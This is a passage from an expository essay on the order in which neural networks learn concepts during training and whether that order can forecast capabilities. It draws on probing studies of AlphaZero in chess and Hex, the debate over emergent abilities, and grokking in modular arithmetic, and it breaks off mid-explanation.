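# The order in which neural networks learn concepts, and whether it can forecast capabilities

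## What it means for a concept to appear during training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and makes thousands or millions of small corrections to them until the network's outputs are good, for example until its chess moves win games or its predicted words match real text. A trained network can do many things that the untrained one could not, but it does not learn them all at once. Researchers who save copies of the network during training can later work out roughly when each ability appeared, and in what order.

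People make three claims about the order in which networks learn concepts, and they are easy to confuse. The order is stable if it is the same across training runs. It resembles the human order if children or students learn the same things in the same sequence. It gives useful warning if someone watching the early part of a run could tell, in time to act, that a particular concept would appear later. None of these implies the others. A network could learn concepts in the same order every time, but in an order that no child follows. A stable order could also be useless as a warning if the last concept appears moments after the one before it.

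During training, a network may acquire concepts, skills or capabilities. A concept is a property of the input, such as "the queen can be captured", that a network may or may not represent internally. A skill is the ability to do a narrow task whose answers can be scored, such as turning a singular noun into a plural. A capability is the ability to complete some broader task of practical consequence. Concepts and skills are much easier to measure than capabilities, but the worry is about whether there will be warning before new capabilities appear.

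### Steps, checkpoints, seeds and activations

In each training step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In each run, they trained the network for a million steps, with 4,096 chess positions in each batch, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete working network that anyone with the file can test years later.

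The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely we can date when a concept appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of openly published language models, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at each of steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. If a skill arrives at step 20,400, we can tell from the checkpoints only that it was missing at step 20,000 and present at step 21,000.

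The starting values of the parameters are random, and in many recipes so is the order of the training examples. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds can give quite different results. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to find when each model could complete a string that it had already seen once in the same text. The training step at which this ability appeared varied widely from seed to seed. Some runs of the smaller models never gained it, while all ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes.

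Activations are the numbers a network computes, layer by layer, as it turns a particular input into an output. They change with the input, while the parameters at a given checkpoint stay the same. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, with 16,384 activations at the end of each (256 for every square of the board). If the network represents the fact that the queen can be captured, that information must be somewhere in the activations.

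### Two ways to date an arrival

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains to read a concept off the activations. McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. "Has the bishop pair" returns 1 if the side to play still has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. Ordinary code can compute this for a hundred thousand positions from human games. One then runs the same positions through a checkpoint, records the activations z at some layer, and looks for the weights w and the constant b that make

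g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

come as close as possible to the concept's true value. (For yes-or-no concepts a further function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.) The score that counts is the one on positions left out of the fitting. Doing this again at every checkpoint gives a curve of probe accuracy against training time, and the emergence time of the concept is the first checkpoint at which the curve passes a chosen threshold.

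The board already determines whether a player has both bishops, and no amount of computation can add information about it. Training changes how easy that information is to extract, and at some point a weighted sum of activations is enough. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could work out the concept for itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Even a weighted sum of 16,384 numbers might fit noise, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random values. They trained others on the raw board to see how much the network's own computation had helped.

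A successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept, because the information may be present without affecting the output, as Kendiukhov (2025) points out in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued much of what activations contain, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from presence alone. To show use, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether its output changes. Baherwani and colleagues did this with attention patterns, the internal weightings that set how much each earlier word counts in a prediction. They copied a few of these patterns from the first checkpoint that solved a task into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance.

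The other way to date a concept's arrival is to test the network on the same questions at every checkpoint and score its answers, without examining its internals. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with simple tasks such as turning "run" into "running", and define the emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a threshold. Baherwani and colleagues use a single prompt and look for the first checkpoint at which the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) is correct. This gives a clear date for one prompt but not for the whole skill, since they found that different prompts for the same copying task succeed at different times. Accuracy also fluctuates between checkpoints, so *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) counts a task as acquired only when accuracy stays at 50% or more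 for three checkpoints in a row.

The two methods can place a concept's appearance at different training steps. A probe might detect a concept at step 5,000 that doesn't affect the model's answers until step 20,000. If such gaps exist and are regular, probes could give early warning of changes in the model's answers.

### From an order to a forecast

The simplest forecast relies on the order in which concepts appeared in past runs. If A came before B and B before C in every past run, and a model still in training has learned B but not C, then C may be next. Liu and colleagues suggest that, for their tasks, a developer could use this kind of forecast to check whether a model in training is ahead of or behind schedule. Kendiukhov gives a safety motive for forecasting, which is to spot precursors of unsafe behaviour while there is still time to intervene in training.

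C might never appear, as the smaller Pythia models show. The order also doesn't tell us how long C will take to appear. If C follows B by a hundred steps in one run and by fifty thousand in the next, the order is the same in both, so a prediction of timing based on it would be badly wrong in at least one run. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports a milder case, in which the step at which models learned hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 across three seeds, though they still learned easy tasks early and hard ones late.

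Networks do not always learn concepts in a consistent order. In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks to produce sixteen binary digits, each of which depended on three digits of the input. The networks learned the output digits abruptly, in an order that differed with each random seed. This is to be expected, because the digits were by construction about equally hard and none was a prerequisite for another, so little except chance could determine which came first. A stable order needs a cause, such as a difference in difficulty or one skill's dependence on another.

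### Absolute and relative thresholds

The discussion so far has relied on a chosen threshold, and the type of threshold can change which of two skills appears first. An absolute threshold is a fixed score, such as 50% correct, that is the same for every model. A relative threshold is a fixed fraction of the best or final score that the same model reaches on that task.

A model might reach 30% on skill X at step 1,000 and end training at 32%. On skill Y, it might reach 60% at step 1,000 and 95% at step 5,000, with no checkpoints in between, and then stay at 95%.

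| Threshold | Skill X appears | Skill Y appears | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of final score | step 1,000 (needs 28.8%) | step 5,000 (needs 85.5%) | X |
| Fixed 50% | never | step 1,000 | Y |

Both rules are valid. A relative threshold marks when a model has nearly finished improving at a skill, however bad it remains, while an absolute threshold marks when the model is good enough by an outside standard. The absolute threshold has two advantages for forecasting. A model stuck at 32% does not have the skill in any sense that would matter to a worried observer, and a relative threshold can't be computed during the run because it depends on the final score. The choice also matters for real models, since Liu and colleagues find much weaker agreement between them under relative thresholds. However, a fixed 50% threshold is meaningless on questions with two options, because guessing is enough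 to reach it.

### Measuring agreement between two orders

To say that two runs learn things in "much the same order" one needs a number. The usual one is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Rank the n skills by emergence time in each run, take for each skill the difference d between its two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated orders. Suppose one run learns five skills in the order P, Q, R, S, T and another learns them in the order P, R, Q, S, T. The ranks of Q and R each differ by 1 between the runs, and the other ranks are the same. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

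The formula holds only if there are no ties, which are common in this field. Two skills may arrive between the same pair of checkpoints. Many skills may never arrive, and Liu and colleagues tie all of those for last place, just after the end of training. The standard remedy gives tied items the average of the ranks they occupy and then computes an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. This works, but the result can be high even when two models learn skills in very different orders. Suppose two models learn the same five of ten skills, in exactly opposite orders, and neither learns the other five. The rank correlation over all ten is still about 0.72 because the models agree on which skills are out of reach, but it would be a poor guide to which of the learnable skills comes next. ρ also ignores elapsed time. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers it by the same amount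 whether they arrived one checkpoint apart or half a training run apart.

### The objection from metrics

A well-known argument holds that the sudden appearance of abilities is, in many cases, an illusion. It was first made about model size. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities" that were absent in small language models and present in large ones, with a sharp jump that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jump often comes from how the models are scored.

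Their central example is arithmetic, where an answer counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p and errors are independent, its accuracy on answers of L tokens is about p to the power L. As p rises evenly from 0.5 through 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% through 8%, 17% and 33% to 59%. On a graph, the model seems to fail for a long time and then suddenly learn the task, although its per-token accuracy has risen steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that even if a hidden score rises smoothly, a test that reports only whether the score is above some cut-off can show a sudden jump.

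Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the metric, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance on multiplication and addition improved smoothly instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than two hundred tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by inventing a harsh enough metric.

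This is strong evidence that a jump in accuracy proves little by itself, though, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, it does not show that jumps never happen. The measure they used to search for jumps can also miss them. It divides the range of performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5 on this measure, below the cut-off, though most people would call the last change a jump.

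Later studies of checkpoints found abrupt changes that remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed three models through training on MMLU, a set of four-option examination questions. Accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing, until the models' loss (their average error in predicting text) fell to about 2.2, and then it rose. The probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same point. The trend in the Brier score (the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth) also changed there, but the score had already been improving, so it is weaker evidence. Baherwani and colleagues likewise tracked the probability of a single correct token, which is not raised to the power L and so avoids that source of apparent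 jumps, and found that it rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints. Some jumps are therefore real, at least on the scale of a thousand steps.

The dispute matters less for the study of order than it might seem, because an order does not need jumps. Two skills can both improve smoothly throughout training, and one will still pass 50% before the other. But the objection does cast doubt on the dates, and scoring the same model differently can even reverse the order. Suppose a skill with one-token answers has per-token accuracies of 40%, 60% and 70% at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, while a skill with five-token answers has 60%, 80% and 90%. When each token is scored separately, the five-token skill is above 50% at step 1,000 and the one-token skill at step 2,000. When only whole answers count, the five-token skill scores about 8% at step 1,000 and 33% at step 2,000, and does not pass 50%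 until step 3,000, after the one-token skill.

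## Chess and Hex: what AlphaZero learned, and when

Chess players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position, and programmers have written exact formulas for many of these concepts. A researcher studying when a network begins to represent an exposed king can therefore compute the right answer for any position. AlphaZero is an especially useful case because it never saw a human game, so a human-like order in its learning would have to come from the game itself or from the way networks learn. In a language model, such an order might come from the human-written text it trains on.

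### Training by self-play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's outcome, between −1 and 1 (the value). The search simulates many continuations, concentrating on the moves that look best so far, and produces better move probabilities than the network's own. In the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, it made 800 simulations before each move. The program played against itself using this search, and each training step moved the policy towards the search's probabilities and the value towards the actual result of the game.

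The first games were random. Every 1,000 training steps, an updated copy of the network took over playing the games, so they improved as the network did. McGrath and colleagues examined the network alone, without the search, so their dates for when it learned each concept apply to its immediate judgement of a position. The full program could often work out more by looking ahead.

### What, when and where

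McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up terms its programmers wrote by hand. These include material (the total worth of a side's pieces), mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), king safety, threats, space, and imbalance, which rewards certain combinations of pieces such as two bishops. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts of their own, many of them narrower, such as whether the side to move is in check or whether it can capture the opposing queen.

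For each concept, the researchers trained a separate probe at every layer and at many checkpoints. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. The fitting procedure penalised large weights, so each probe drew on only a small part of a layer's activations. This guards against fitting noise, but it can also make a probe miss part of a concept. For example, a queen can stand on any square, and a probe limited to a few activations may cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger. The probe could then score well below 1 even if the network represents the threat completely.

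McGrath and colleagues plot the scores for one concept as a surface, with the layer on one axis and the training step on the other, and call this a what-when-where plot. The edges at layer 0 (the raw board) and step 0 (the untrained network) serve as controls. Probes for random targets scored zero everywhere.

In many of these plots, probe accuracy is low at every layer until about step 32,000. At later steps, it rises steeply through the first layers and levels off by about the tenth. Stockfish's total score for a position, which sums all its terms, roughly follows this pattern. Probes could hardly predict it early in training, but their accuracy began to rise substantially after step 16,000. By step 64,000, they explained more than three quarters of the score's variation from the tenth layer on.

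Some concepts have no meaningful emergence time. Probes could read simple piece counts from the raw board before any training, and a few pawn concepts never became readable. Others became harder to read after they had appeared, which a single emergence time doesn't show. Beyond about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers, and probe accuracy for threats and imbalance peaked in an early layer and then declined. The network may have used this information in an intermediate calculation and then dropped it, or recoded it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

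### Material first, then most of the rest

To find out which concepts go with the network's own judgement, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value output from the concepts alone. They fitted

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b),

where c₁ to c₆ are Stockfish's scores for material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space, rescaled so that their weights are comparable. The function tanh keeps the answer between −1 and 1. They chose the weights that brought v̂ as close as possible to AlphaZero's value on 100,000 positions, and did this again for different checkpoints. A large weight on king safety at some checkpoint means that, with the other five scores held fixed, positions with a safer king tend to get a higher value from the network.

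Material came first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, when probes also began to predict many such concepts accurately. In a second fit, McGrath and colleagues used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, which gives each piece's value in pawns. These values approached the conventional ones (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and had settled by 128,000 steps.

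The network learned standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. Before that, it gave the twenty possible first moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted the two most popular human choices, advancing the king's pawn (written 1. e4) or the queen's pawn (1. d4) by two squares. It adopted 1. e4 over about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. The combined probability of Black's four usual replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. For White's second move after 1. e4 e5, the network briefly favoured a pawn advance, then switched to the knight move that people normally play.

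Understanding material might be a prerequisite for learning the rest. A player who does not know that a rook is worth more than a pawn gains little from a mobile rook, and a bad opening does no harm if neither side can exploit it. McGrath and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind as a hypothesis, but they did not delay the learning of material in one run to see whether the network also learned openings later.

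The sequence is also less definite than the dates suggest. The 2022 journal version fitted the weights on three training runs and used a statistical test to find when each weight first differed from zero. Material and space both pass this test at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility pass it only after 8,000 steps and do not grow substantially until 32,000. The 2021 version had described space as a late arrival with a low weight. A weight that is reliably above zero early on but stays small would fit both descriptions, so the choice of threshold can move space from near the end of the order to a tie for first with material, which leads under either rule.

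All the dates for these weights (2,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 128,000) are a thousand times a power of two, which suggests that the researchers fitted them at widely spaced checkpoints. If so, the network could have learned a concept dated to 32,000 at any time in the previous 16,000 steps. With that spacing, and with so many probe curves starting to rise together, the evidence supports only a coarse order, in which material comes early and most other concepts follow close together, rather than a ranking of two hundred concepts.

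### A world champion reads the games

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, looked for differences between checkpoints by studying games they played against each other, before he had seen the other results. He studied 100 games for each of three pairings: 16,000 steps against 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000.

Kramnik judged that the 16,000-step version had only a crude grasp of material. It entered exchanges that lost pieces, and the 32,000-step version beat it in all 100 games. The 32,000-step version won only one game against the 64,000-step version, drawing 20 and losing 79. Kramnik attributed this mainly to king safety, because the 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, the program was better at judging which attacks would succeed, and it would sometimes accept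 a sacrificed piece, defend, and win with the extra material. This is one expert's reading of games from a single run, but he reached it without Stockfish's formulas or any probe, and it gives the same rough sequence.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill (short forcing sequences that win a piece or give checkmate) before positional skill, where the benefit comes many moves later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this happens because the policy spreads its probability over almost every move early in training, so a search with a fixed number of simulations can't look far ahead. As the policy learns to discard bad moves, the search can look further ahead with the same number of simulations, and the program can start to assess slow plans.

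To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and successive checkpoints played 100 games from each. The results are in Elo, the chess rating scale. A 365-point lead corresponds to a score of about 89%, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Stronger version against weaker | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
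| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, and it is weak even by that standard. The gaps are only 22 and 29 points. The stronger version also lost less often in the quiet openings than in the sharp ones. Its rating gain was lower in the quiet openings because more games were drawn, and such openings may produce more draws at any level of skill. If positional skill simply came later, we would expect its gains to overtake the tactical ones eventually, but they had not by 128,000 steps.

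### Stability across runs

McGrath and colleagues repeated all their probes on a second training run with a different seed. They found the development of concepts remarkably consistent and published both sets of plots, but did not report a rank correlation or list the emergence times for the two runs. A single repetition can reveal gross instability, but not how often two concepts would emerge in a different order over, say, twenty runs.

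Outside researchers could not check the result directly because DeepMind did not release the network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) instead used Leela Chess Zero, an open project in which volunteers' computers generate the self-play games. One family of its models has the same architecture as AlphaZero and a public archive of checkpoints. Hammersborg and Strümke probed 12 of these checkpoints for eight concepts, including check, a threat to either queen and doubled pawns, with random labels as a control. They reported a "striking similarity" between their plots and AlphaZero's.

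This is a stronger test than a second seed, since different people ran the training with different games. But the eight concepts do not include mobility, king safety or space, so the most interesting part of the sequence remains untested. We also can't compare when the two networks learned each concept, because the number of games per model version varied in the Leela project, and Hammersborg and Strümke could not match its versions to AlphaZero's training steps.

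AlphaZero's move choices are much less stable than the concepts that probes can detect in it. The clearest case is the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White develops a bishop on the third move. Black's two main replies are a knight move that begins the Berlin defence and the more traditional pawn move to a6. Experts now consider them about equally good. McGrath and colleagues compared the policies of four training runs after a million steps.

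| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each run settled firmly on one reply, with two runs choosing each. Neither reply was strongly favoured, so chance could decide between them, as it could for the output digits that Baherwani and colleagues' small networks learned in random order. Self-play may then have reinforced the choice, because a program that plays one defence more often generates more games in which to improve at it. Predicting run 2 from run 1 would have worked for material but not for the reply to the Ruy Lopez.

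When AlphaZero learns a concept also depends on how it is trained. The random games that filled the buffer at the start were gone within 250 steps, so they do not explain why openings took 25,000 steps to learn. By then the program had replaced its self-play network 25 times. McGrath and colleagues expect that replacing the network faster or slower would shift the onset, but they examined only the settings that gave the strongest player. A forecaster therefore could not apply a figure such as 32,000 steps to an AlphaZero trained another way.

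In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) show how much the supply of examples matters. They searched the finished network's activations for directions that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected, and treated each direction as a concept. They then trained an early checkpoint, from step 16,000, to copy the finished network's moves in a small set of positions that illustrated one concept. After 50 passes through the set, the early network agreed with the finished one on new positions of the same kind about as often as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

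At 16,000 steps, the network could already learn these concepts, which ordinary training would have taught it much later. They are a small selection, because the requirement that an early checkpoint lack the concept had removed 97.6% of the candidates. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that every concept learned late required the network to master a prerequisite first. Some may have come late only because the right examples were rare.

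### Beginners and five centuries of openings

The main evidence for a human-like order is that material was the first major term to matter in AlphaZero's value estimate, and piece values are among the first things beginners learn. But McGrath and colleagues had no data on beginners and did not examine when novices come to appreciate mobility or king safety. The match therefore covers only one concept and relies on common knowledge about how people teach chess.

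They did have data on history. From a large archive they took all 135 recorded games from between 1400 and 1800, 1,175 from the next half-century, 9,615 from the half-century after that, and about 10,000 for each decade since 1900. For each period they measured how varied White's first moves were, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₂₀ log₂ p₂₀),

where p₁ to p₂₀ are the shares of the twenty legal first moves. If every game began with the same move, H would be 0 bits. Twenty equally common moves give log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power H turns the figure into an equivalent number of equally likely moves.

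| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy, three runs | 4.32 bits (20 moves) | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits (about 7 to 8 moves) |
| Recorded human games | 0.33 bits, 1400–1800 (about 1.3 moves) | 1.87 bits, late 20th century (about 3.7 moves) |

AlphaZero started by playing every opening move and later discarded most of them, while human players started almost exclusively with 1. e4 and slowly added alternatives. Part of this contrast arises because AlphaZero's record includes its first random games, whereas the fifteenth-century players whose games survive already knew how to play, and nobody recorded what they had tried as children. The human record also covers a community over many generations rather than a single learner. The variety left in AlphaZero's openings at the end of training is partly artificial, because the designers added noise to the self-play games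 to encourage exploration and the policy learned from those games. The comparison shows that AlphaZero did not retrace the history of opening fashion, but it doesn't show whether an individual person learns chess concepts in a similar order.

Human players long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse than the alternative, and came to appreciate it only after Kramnik championed it at the highest level. By contrast, in one of the runs that favoured it, AlphaZero adopted it after about 100,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training.

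If AlphaZero goes on to learn concepts that people don't have, its order of learning must also stop resembling the human order at some point. To look for such concepts, Schut and colleagues compared two strong versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, and searched positions where the two disagreed on the best move. They kept concepts that fitted the network's activations on AlphaZero's games better than those on human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles of the same kinds. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The researchers acknowledge that, with only four players, all of whom saw the solutions, the gain might partly reflect a general readiness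 to consider strange moves.

### Hex: boards that only the right concept can win

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether AlphaZero can act on concepts as well as encode them. They used Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling six-sided cells, each trying to connect their own two edges of the board with an unbroken chain. They studied publicly available agents that Andy Jones had trained with the AlphaZero method on a 9×9 board, and followed the main one through about 20 checkpoints.

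Their nine concepts are patterns that Hex players teach to newcomers. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and completes the link. Six others concern whether a chain can connect, such as larger links in the middle of the board, guaranteed connections to an edge, and ladders, in which one side repeatedly blocks the other along a row. The last two concepts mark moves to avoid. A dead cell can't affect the result no matter who fills it, and a captured cell is already effectively controlled by one player.

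The probes had to distinguish boards that contained a pattern from boards with the same number of pieces scattered differently. As a control, Lovering and colleagues shuffled the cells of every board in the same random way and trained a second set of probes on the shuffled boards. The shuffling keeps all the information but destroys the geometry of the game. They subtracted the second set's accuracy from the first set's and called the difference selectivity.

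They also built 100 test boards for each concept. In the test for the bridge, the opponent attacks one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it replies in the other. Every other reply had to lose because the training reward depends only on who wins, so an agent with several winning moves may choose a slow one. For dead and captured cells, the agent passed the test if it finished the game without filling them.

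By the end of training, probes could detect most of the patterns, and the agent could use all seven favourable ones to win. It began to improve on the tests about halfway through the run, passing them first with search and later with the policy network alone. Test performance also rose 5% above its starting level before probe accuracy did. The exceptions were the ladders, which even the control probes could detect easily.

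For most patterns, then, behaviour changed before the probe results did, so the probes would have given no warning that the full program was about to start using bridges. This is probably because the search uses the rules of the game to explore possible continuations, and can find the saving move in a forced position even if the network does not yet represent bridges. Training then pulls the policy towards the search's choices, and the network comes to represent the pattern as a result. The finding may not carry over to systems without a search, in which any new behaviour has to come from the network itself.

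A more graded measurement did change earlier than the pass rate. For the bridge, the agent chose the correct move reliably from about 60% of the way through training, but that move's score began to stand out from the alternatives' scores well before then. Lovering and colleagues wondered whether the agent was first learning which cells are neighbours, a prerequisite for building chains. They compared the network's internal representations of the 81 cells and found that those of neighbouring cells became similar only after the first gains on the tests. The search would not have needed the network to learn this, since the rules already specify which cells are neighbours.

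Lovering and colleagues also found that simple and complicated Hex patterns developed in parallel, with no "obvious order or curriculum". This is broadly consistent with the chess results, where most concepts also rose together and material was the main exception. Hex has no counterpart to material because all its pieces have the same worth. Small differences in timing could also be missed with only about 20 checkpoints. Lovering and colleagues checked their main results on three other agents with different widths or depths, but they did not compare training runs that differed only in random seed.

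Dead and captured cells remained a weakness. Probes detected them less well than the other patterns, and at the end of training the agent still filled such cells in 25% of the tests. It had little reason to stop, because it was rewarded only for winning and a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already won. From one winning position, it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A human teacher would present dead cells as basic knowledge, but they mattered much less for the agent, so a forecast based on what people find elementary would have been wrong here.

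### Encoding a concept and using it

The forced tests show that the Hex agent could do what a concept requires, but not that it used the information the probes found to do so. Lovering and colleagues did not, for example, check whether the agent failed to complete bridges on the same boards where a probe failed to detect them. All the tests for favourable patterns also had much the same form, with a chain about to be connected or cut, so an agent might have passed several with one general habit of responding to such threats.

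A network can encode a concept without using it directly to evaluate positions. In chess, probes could read imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one, and its weight in the value estimate stayed close to zero. Even when a concept has a large weight, the network may not be using it. For instance, the side with more pieces usually has more moves available, so measures of material and mobility overlap, and the weight fitted to one can reflect the effect of the other.

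A probe may also respond to something other than the concept it is meant to read. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst errors of their probe for Stockfish's total score. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White's position far more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for the coming capture or recapture, because Stockfish searches until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so it is more useful for its network to represent the coming moves. The probe had found information that resembles Stockfish's score in most positions but differs from it when a queen is under attack.

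Settling the matter requires an intervention, which is difficult in chess. Suppose a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook that can capture the queen. Moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so the experimenter has changed two concepts at once. Altering the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its output may then be meaningless.

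Later studies of chess networks have mostly examined finished models, so they offer evidence about how networks use concepts but little about when they learn them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) traces Stockfish's evaluation terms through the layers of a chess network and finds that the network's preferences among them fluctuate in the early layers and settle in layers 6 to 10, where its tournament and puzzle results also level off. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies probes to a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions from ordinary games, so high scores there might not carry over to unfamiliar positions. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in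 a Frozen Chess Transformer*, intervened on a network that imitates human players, removing single components and measuring the effect on its chosen moves. Nobody appears to have done the same at successive checkpoints of AlphaZero, which would show when it began to use king safety rather than when a probe could first detect it.

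## Modular arithmetic: progress hidden before a sudden jump

In chess and Hex, researchers could test whether a network represented a concept, but could not follow the whole calculation that used the concept. Networks trained on modular arithmetic are small enough that researchers can trace the whole calculation, so they can determine when the internal changes behind a new skill occur as well as when the skill appears.

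Modular arithmetic works like a clock, where counting returns to zero on reaching a fixed number called the modulus. For example, 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 61 comes after 60. The researchers trained the networks on part of a table and tested them on the rest.

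In their most dramatic example, a network was trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed almost no sign of solving unseen ones until step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score on them only near step one million. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

The test score at step 50,000 would have given no sign of the later jump. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalised within the 100,000 steps allowed, even with 95% of the table to train on. The delay also depended strongly on the amount of training data. In a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training share was around 25 to 30%, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

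### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied one such network, a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 steps, each using all the training pairs. They found from its trained parameters that the network adds numbers by placing them on a circle and adding their angles.

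For a whole number k, called a frequency, each number n can be placed on a circle at k × n/113 of a full turn. With k = 14, the number 60 lands at 840/113 turns, which is seven full turns and 49/113 of another. Ignoring full turns, the number 70 lands at 76/113. Adding the two positions gives 125/113, which is the same point as 12/113. The correct answer to 60 + 70 modulo 113 is 17, which also lands at 12/113, since 14 × 17 = 238 and 238 is 12 more than 2 × 113.

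The network does this with sines and cosines. Writing w for 2πk/113, its first layer of parameters turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The middle of the network multiplies these together, following the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. The output layer then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

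One frequency is not enough to separate the right answer, 17, clearly from every wrong one. With k = 14, the wrong answer 25 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the 1 for 17, but k = 35 gives it −0.990. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the cosines. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 only about 1.4.

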